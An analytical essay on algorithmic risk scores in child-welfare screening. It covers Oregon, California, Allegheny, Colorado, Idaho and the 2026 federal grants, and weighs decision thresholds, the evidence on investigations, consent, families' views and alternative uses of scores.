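Jake Sunderland, the spokesman for the Oregon Department of Human Services, denied that its decision to stop using the tool was connected with the press coverage. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022), he said that the tool included a "fairness correction" for bias in the data. He said the agency was dropping the tool because the state was adopting Structured Decision Making, which uses information about the specific family, and could not incorporate a score based on aggregate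 data.

This is unconvincing as a technical explanation, because each score comes from one family's records and a screener could look at it beside a completed form. The new federal grants also encourage agencies to combine models with their existing tools. But the agency may have had a good practical reason not to give screeners two results that could conflict. It had also decided to replace its screening process in 2021, before the press coverage.

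In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 contested algorithms, 24 of which their owners had abandoned. They suspect that organisations often have reasons for dropping an algorithm beyond those they give publicly. Both explanations could be partly true in Oregon, where the agency had made its tool harder to defend by introducing it in a way that hid its effect.

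Oregon had considered at least four other child-welfare algorithms. It paused a pilot of one meant to help decide when children could return from foster care. The others concerned the risk of death or severe injury, whether to place a child in foster care, and where to place the child.

### New Zealand and California: refusal on ethical grounds

New Zealand's government planned to predict maltreatment by the age of five, but dropped the plan before anyone could find out whether the model worked in practice. The objection that children are not "lab rats" was about whether the government should run such a project at all, so making the model more accurate would not have resolved it.

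California's refusal is a clearer case, because there was evidence that its model was accurate. The state spent $195,273 over two years on a model from Emily Putnam-Hornstein's team. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the state had examined how the tool might affect racial equity and stopped because of what it found. This was probably the trial model that identified future foster-care entries much better than the state's Structured Decision Making form. If so, California kept the less accurate tool because it gave more weight to racial equity.

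### The federal push in 2026

The federal government now promotes predictive models. In December 2025 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) held a meeting with representatives of 21 state and local agencies. StateScoop reported that only four of the states represented had counties using the models. One was Oregon, although the state had dropped its hotline score in 2022.

The ACF brief followed in March 2026 and cites randomised trials and other comparisons as evidence that the tools have the "potential" to improve safety, save time and reduce disparities. That wording is fair, given the borderline results from Colorado. But the brief also recommends predictive models for recruiting foster carers and matching them with children, and trials of hotline screening and supervision provide little evidence about those uses.

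The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered $6 million in grants on 28 May (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). On 13 August, OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) listed the ten recipients: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000 for a three-year project.

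StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that only some of the 10 jurisdictions plan to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements, finding children permanent homes or reducing paperwork. States that did not receive an award can ask the federal government to pay half of certain costs.

The grant terms require recipients to evaluate their projects, but the time available may limit what they learn. The three-year projects were due to start on 30 September 2026, so they should end in September 2029. If an agency takes a year to build a model that predicts removal within two years, only the first families scored will have been followed for the full two years by then.

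The other condition bans spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, as far as the law permits. The notice also describes bias-free decisions as a purpose of risk assessment. It is unclear whether the ban covers comparing the model's accuracy for Black and white children, which is one of the most important checks an agency can make.

### Los Angeles and Idaho

Los Angeles County began using its model for supervisors in three offices in 2021 and has since extended it to the whole county. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Safe and Stable Futures, associates the model with falls of 23 percent in child deaths and near-deaths and about 20 percent in repeat referrals.

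These figures are weak evidence of an effect. Deaths and near-deaths are rare enough that their number varies a lot by chance. If they fell from 100 in one period to 77 in the next, a change at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in twelve with no change in the underlying risk. Other changes in the county could also have contributed.

Idaho's agency planned to pilot its system in January 2026 and launch it statewide in March. One part of the system shows a risk score when a referral arrives, another helps supervisors follow cases, and a third maps family relationships. Lance McCleve, who leads the project, told StateScoop that the model flags cases with a high likelihood of maltreatment in the near future. He hopes it will reduce unnecessary investigations and direct more families to preventive help. This may be possible, since the state judged the child safe in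 89 percent of the cases it assessed, according to figures from the Heritage Foundation.

By June, the model was in use statewide, according to Brodsky, who gave no results from it. Idaho does not appear to have published any since. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *New data tools help children move to permanent homes sooner* (2026) gives more detail about a separate project, in which AI searched the notes of about 2,000 past cases for 52 indicators relevant to finding children a permanent home. The AI took about 30 minutes per case, compared with four hours for a person. That project does not predict risk, so its success is little evidence of how well the hotline score works.

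Idaho has also become an example for other states. Alex Adams, the federal official promoting the models, took over Idaho's health and welfare department in June 2024, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Former Idaho health official brings same foster home focus to federal post*. But the state planned only about two months between the pilot and the statewide launch, and it was also expanding its workforce. Comparing the years before and after would have the same weakness as Oregon's comparison. Idaho could still learn a lot by showing the score for a random half of families, because it receives about as many referrals in six weeks as the Colorado trial covered in 16 months.

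## Should a score help decide which families are investigated?

Even an accurate score leaves an agency to decide how many needless investigations it will accept for each child it protects. A short formula makes that choice explicit. Let *p* be the chance that an investigation would prevent serious harm to a child. *B* is the benefit of preventing the harm, less the distress the investigation causes that family. *C* is the cost of intruding on a family that did not need it. An investigation is worthwhile if:

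p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If preventing the harm matters nine times as much as avoiding a needless investigation, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10 percent. If it matters three times as much, the threshold is 25 percent. The agency accepts nine needless investigations for each child it protects at the 10 percent threshold, and three at the 25 percent threshold.

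No data set contains *B* and *C*, so two people can agree about every risk and still disagree about whom to investigate. *B* and *C* also differ between families. For example, *B* is larger for a baby than for a teenager if the same violence is more likely to kill the baby. An agency that can't visit everyone needs a higher threshold, because each visit takes time that could have gone to another child.

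### High risk does not always mean high benefit

The formula needs the chance that an investigation would help, but the AFST and the Colorado tool estimate the chance of removal. Even a perfect estimate of harm would not be enough, because it would not show whether an investigation would help. In an invented example, family A has a long history and a caseworker who already visits every week. Family B has little history, but the mother has just started drinking again.

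| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of serious harm without an investigation | 48% | 14% |
| Risk with an investigation | 44% | 2% |
| Chance that an investigation prevents the harm | 4% | 12% |

At a threshold of 10 percent, the agency should investigate only family B, even though family A is in far more danger. At 25 percent, it should investigate neither. In the notation of Coston and colleagues, the bottom row is P(*Y*⁰ = 1 | *X*) − P(*Y*¹ = 1 | *X*), as long as investigations never cause the harm. Their counterfactual model estimates only the first term.

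Defenders of the AFST can reply, in part, that Version 2 learned from referrals the county had investigated, so a high score suggests that an investigator would find something serious enough for a judge to act on. That is closer to *p* than a general forecast of trouble. But the score doesn't show whether the child would be better off in foster care, or whether the existing caseworker would have found the problem anyway.

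Grimon and Mills tested how much an agency could achieve by knowing risk alone. Their hypothetical rule investigated the 30 percent of children who later suffered the most harm, though nobody could have identified them at the time of the call. The rule would have done better than the Colorado teams with the tool only if each investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. That is slightly more than the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. Their assumption that two-thirds of the families the teams had investigated would have been no worse off without a visit also favoured the rule.

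### Do investigations help?

The AFST's default provides some of the best evidence on how investigations affect children. Families just above and just below the line for a default investigation are nearly alike, but the county investigates more of those above it, so any later difference between their children is probably due to the investigations. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey made this comparison in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (2025) and found that children just above the line had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the referral. The effects were similar across race, sex and age.

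*Ignore progressives child welfare probes work* (2025), an advocacy article about the study from Independent Women, reports that investigated children were 33 percent less likely to have an injury-related Medicaid claim within 60 days, while wellness visits rose by 28 percent and immunisations by 30 percent. The rise in routine visits makes it less likely that injury claims fell because frightened parents were avoiding doctors.

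A 33 percent fall can still be a small benefit per family. If 3 in 100 children would otherwise have had an injury claim in that period, investigations would prevent a claim for 1 child in 100, so *p* for that outcome would be 1 percent. To justify an investigation on those grounds alone, *B* would have to be at least 99 times *C*, which is hard to defend for an ordinary injury. Investigations may also prevent neglect or later abuse that wouldn't appear in two months of claims. The results apply to families near the line and are weak evidence about a family that scores 5.

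The study also found that investigations made parents more likely to go to jail. This may be part of the benefit if the parent was hurting the child, but it may seriously harm the child as well as the parent if the investigator came across an unrelated offence.

Grimon (2026) estimated how interventions affect mothers, using the fact that some investigators intervene more readily than others. Interventions increased mothers' enrolment in mental-health and addiction treatment for a year, even when the agency had not required it, and did not affect their earnings or employment. But in borderline cases, an intervention could lead to years of involvement with social services. Whether this helps or harms the mother depends on whether she received help she wanted.

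An older study, *Household, family, and child risk factors after an investigation* (Campbell, Cook and colleagues, 2010), is less encouraging. It found that investigated households did not improve relative to others on common risk factors that services might change, whether or not the maltreatment was confirmed. Investigated families may have had worse prospects to begin with, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one at the AFST's cutoff. Both results could also be true, since a visit could make a home safer for two months without changing the problems that led to the call.

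### The case for using a score

Without a model, which referrals are investigated depends partly on which screener is on duty. In Allegheny, for example, the racial gap in decisions varied from screener to screener. A score gives every screener the same summary of a family's records, and the agency can test the score against later outcomes, which it can't do with a hunch.

Grimon and Mills calculated that most California children confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier referral that nobody investigated, which suggests that the errors are serious. But an agency deciding whom to visit needs to know what share of the children it screens out later become victims. Suppose an agency screens out 10,000 children and 500 of them later become confirmed victims. Those 500 could be most of the county's first-time victims even though they are only 5 percent of the children screened out,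 so investigating all 10,000 would fall short of even the 10 percent threshold.

This is also the strongest practical argument for a ranking. If the highest-scoring 1,000 of those children included 200 of the future victims, the rate among them would be 20 percent. If investigations prevented the harm half the time, *p* would be 10 percent, just enough to meet the lower threshold. The agency would have a reason to look again at those 1,000 families and leave the other 9,000 alone. The federal Administration for Children and Families similarly says that low scores can help agencies divert families who do not need the system.

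Dare and Gambrill made the ethical case for using a score in their review for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, written before the launch. They argued that a model's errors and stigma must be compared with those of the method it replaces. Since they believed that predictive models make fewer errors than professionals or point systems, they saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". By this argument, a county that rejects the more accurate method would have to justify failing to protect more children and disturbing more families.

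A model can be the most accurate available at predicting removal and still be worse than an experienced screener at recognising which families a visit would help. That is an ethical argument against using such a model, though Dare and Gambrill found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate instrument. Their position is sound if "accurate" refers to the right outcome.

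They also attached conditions to their approval, including staff training, continued monitoring and enough money to respond to what the tool finds. They cited a World Health Organization principle that a screening programme needs an effective treatment for the condition it detects. Dare had previously argued that services for maltreatment meet this standard. The evidence from the AFST's line supports that view for short-term injuries, but Campbell and colleagues' results cast doubt on it for the underlying problems. Dare and Gambrill also warned the county not to treat the tool as a chance to cut staff.

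### The case against

Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, is the best-known critic of the AFST and devoted a chapter of *Automating Inequality* (2018) to it. She calls the tool a form of poverty profiling. In her view, the model wrongly treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting, because the county's records cover poor families more fully than rich ones. It may also discourage parents from seeking help that could later count against them.

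Eubanks was writing about Version 1, before the county dropped public-benefit records from the model. The county can reply that screeners working without a model see many of the same records and may hold the same prejudices about poor families. This weakens the claim that the tool introduced the bias, but it doesn't justify keeping records that cover only people who use public services. In 2020, two of the AFST's developers left such records out of another model for the same county. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado explain in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (2020) that the county held behavioural-health records only for people on public insurance, which might have biased the results.

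### Consent and the right to contest a score

Parents gave their information to a clinic or a housing office for other purposes. Dare and Gambrill accepted that meaningful consent may be impossible, because people often can't get essential services without giving their data. They still thought the AFST was defensible, partly because it uses the records only after someone has raised a concern about a child. They also assumed that a diligent screener was already entitled to look up the same information. However, they recommended rules for using records about relatives and others who aren't the main subject of the call.

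In its reply, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services went further and said it did not consider consent and privacy relevant, because it already had the right to use the data and the tool showed its results only to staff who could see the records anyway. But combining hundreds of details about everyone named in a call goes beyond opening a file that staff have a legal right to see. The software can combine details that a busy screener would never have weighed together, such as a father's teenage probation and the date of his last clinic visit.

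Requiring consent for each score would not work, since a parent who was hurting a child could refuse. Limiting which records an agency uses, and for how long, is more realistic. Some supporters of the models oppose such limits. Brodsky, for example, recommends that states keep old investigations and screened-out referrals for internal use, because a series of minor reports can reveal a growing danger. Keeping them might improve predictions, but it would also preserve unconfirmed accusations.

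Dare and Gambrill advised the county to show the score only to trained staff who needed it, so that a high score would not stigmatise a family. The county adopted this rule. It protects parents from gossip and from prejudice among other officials, but it also keeps them from knowing about the score, so they can't find or challenge a mistake.

Letting parents object before a decision would often be unsafe, because it would warn an abuser that an investigator might be coming. This concern is much weaker once an investigation has ended, so the agency could then show parents the records behind the score, with the caller's identity removed, and correct any errors before another referral arrives. Families whose referrals the agency screened out would need a different arrangement, since many of them never learn that anyone called.

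### What affected families say

An investigation can be frightening even if it finds nothing. Children's Rights' *Pete Buttigieg’s Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations* recounts how police and a child-protection worker told the former US transportation secretary that he could not be alone with his four-year-old twins until they had looked into allegations against him. The children spent the night with their grandparents, and the allegations proved unfounded. The account doesn't mention a risk score, but a wrongly high score could lead to a similar visit, often to a family with fewer resources.

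For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the system and people who worked in it. In a survey, 19 of the 32 who answered disagreed that current models would improve outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. One mother said that after she called a domestic-violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and removed her child. Several parents said that investigators had searched their cupboards and strip-searched their children, or that this regularly happened to families they worked with.

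Participants' main objection was that better predictions would not improve how the agency responds to families. They wanted housing, childcare, money and treatment, and many saw the agency as punitive. Some also argued that the records reflect the agency's conduct as much as the family's. One said that six open cases meant six times when the agency had not been helpful.

The participants do not represent all affected families. The researchers recruited them through contacts in social work and through an organisation for affected parents, and included few people who had been in foster care as children. People who were left too long in a dangerous home as children might judge a missed investigation more harshly. Some participants supported the models as a modest improvement while larger reforms were under way. But the workers and parents often agreed, so the criticism did not come only from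 people the agency had investigated.

The 2026 federal grants require agencies to involve families in designing and overseeing their models, according to the Administration for Children and Families. Families can say which kinds of error matter most to them, but they may disagree, and the agency would still have to choose between their answers. When Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 parents and social workers, the participants slightly preferred equal error rates across groups to ignoring group membership or flagging all groups equally often, but they rarely agreed about which of two families the tool should treat as riskier.

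### Advice or a default?

An agency that wants to use a score at the hotline can leave the decision entirely to staff, as Colorado did, or make investigation the default for high scores, as Allegheny did. Leaving the decision to staff lets a screener consider whether a high-risk family would benefit from an investigation, for example by noticing that the family already has a weekly visitor. It also avoids treating the difference between a score of 17 and a score of 18 as important. But staff can ignore the score, or use it only when it confirms what they already think.

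A default makes the score more likely to affect decisions. In Allegheny, racial gaps narrowed most among the referrals the default covered. But a default also sets a threshold for *p* without estimating *p*, and only someone who wants to leave the family alone has to give a reason. The county wrote in its reply to Dare and Gambrill that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement, but in practice a screener who disagrees with a high-risk default has to persuade a supervisor.

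The evidence on defaults is mixed. In Colorado, a default would probably have added little once teams could see the score. In Allegheny, results at the threshold suggest that some of the extra investigations prevented injuries. Staffing may explain the difference. Colorado's teams discussed each referral at length, while Allegheny's default may have caught cases that a screener working alone would have missed.

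Workers can find it hard to disagree with a score even when it is only advisory. Those in the 2022 workshops feared that if a child died after they had disagreed with a model, their managers would point to the score. A worker who expects this has a reason to investigate every high-scoring family, whatever the caller said. An agency can reduce the pressure by asking workers to explain briefly in writing why they departed from the score, in either direction, and judging them on that explanation.

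### Using the score to offer help

Hello Baby, which Allegheny launched in September 2020, uses a separate predictive risk model to decide which parents of newborns should get the most help. Every family can use a website, a support line and a text service. Outreach workers from neighbourhood family centres contact families with moderate predicted needs. Until the child turns three, a social worker and another specialist offer families with the greatest needs help with problems such as nappies, transport, eviction and treatment. Parents receive these services only if they agree to them, and they can leave at any time.

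The model estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care before age three. Vaithianathan and colleagues built it from the records of 52,520 children born from 2012 to 2015, of whom 1.8 percent entered care by that age. Because so few children enter care, most of those the model flags will not. Suppose the county offers intensive help to the highest-scoring 5 percent of 13,000 newborns, and this group includes half of all the children who will enter care. About 118 of the 650 children in the group, or 18 percent, would then enter care.

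More than four in five offers would then go to families whose child would not have entered care. This matters much less than it would for investigations, because an unwanted offer does a family little harm. If preventing the harm to a child does 99 times as much good as an unnecessary offer does harm, the threshold for making an offer falls to 1 percent. The main drawback of a wrong flag is that the flagged family may take a place that another family needed more.

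Reaching families before anyone calls the hotline could also help children whom a hotline score cannot, because more than half of the county's deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment occurred without an earlier referral. Only about 15 percent of children born in the county received any of the prevention services in its data.

However, Hello Baby extends scoring to parents whom nobody has accused of anything. Dare and Gambrill had defended the AFST partly because it is used only after someone calls to report a concern. They wrote that scoring every child at birth would lack that justification for proceeding without consent. A few weeks after the birth, Hello Baby sends parents a postcard explaining how to opt out. Parents who miss it can still refuse the help, but they have not agreed to be scored.

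The outreach staff are also mandated reporters. Parents in the workshops feared that contact with services would lead to more reports, and some would rather hide their problems than ask for help. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite research suggesting that such contact leads to few additional reports, if any, and the county trained staff to avoid unnecessary ones. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes preventive systems as a lower-risk alternative that developers turned to after criticism of maltreatment prediction. The risk stays low only if parents can refuse help without consequences. Voluntary help therefore can't replace investigations, since a parent who is hurting a child may decline it.

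### Using the score to check decisions

An agency could also hide the score from screeners and use it to review their decisions. ACF lists quality reviews among the possible uses of these models, and Brodsky reports that Northampton County's tool is used for both screening and quality assurance. Each morning, a supervisor might reread the highest-scoring referrals screened out the day before and the lowest-scoring ones sent for investigation.

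The workload would be manageable. If a quarter of 10,000 referrals a year scored high and screeners decided not to investigate a third of those, the supervisor would have about 830 to reread, or 16 a week. The score would not have influenced the screener's first decision, and the supervisor would look for what the screener might have missed. To protect the child, the supervisor would have to review the referral within a day or two. A slower review could still show which screeners needed training and whether the agency treated similar families differently.

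Some workshop participants wanted agencies to use data to examine their own conduct, and this kind of review comes closer to that. But if the supervisor reverses most high-scoring screen-outs, a high score in effect leads to an investigation by default. The agency would also have to check a random sample of low-scoring referrals, because the scores can't be used to find the dangers the model misses.

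### Doing without a score

An agency without a score would avoid the model's errors and save the cost of maintaining it. It could spend the money on smaller caseloads, better training or direct help for families, as people in the workshops suggested. Two of them also proposed a tool for mandated reporters that would help a teacher decide whether a hungry pupil's family needed a referral or a food bank. Such a tool could reduce the number of needless referrals that reach screeners.

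The savings would provide little help per family. Stapleton and colleagues cite a figure of more than $1 million for Allegheny's payments to the AFST's developers. Divided among the roughly 9,400 referrals the county receives in an average year, $1 million is a little over $100 per referral. Money spent on investigations and foster care is a much larger potential source of help.

Other objections to screening would remain without the score, because screeners would still search parents' records without consent and families would still be unable to challenge a decision they never heard about. An agency that returned to a point system might also get a less accurate ranking, as California's comparison suggests. Giving up the score is easiest to justify where screeners already have the time and information to choose well, or where the agency has no useful help to offer the families a model would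 identify.
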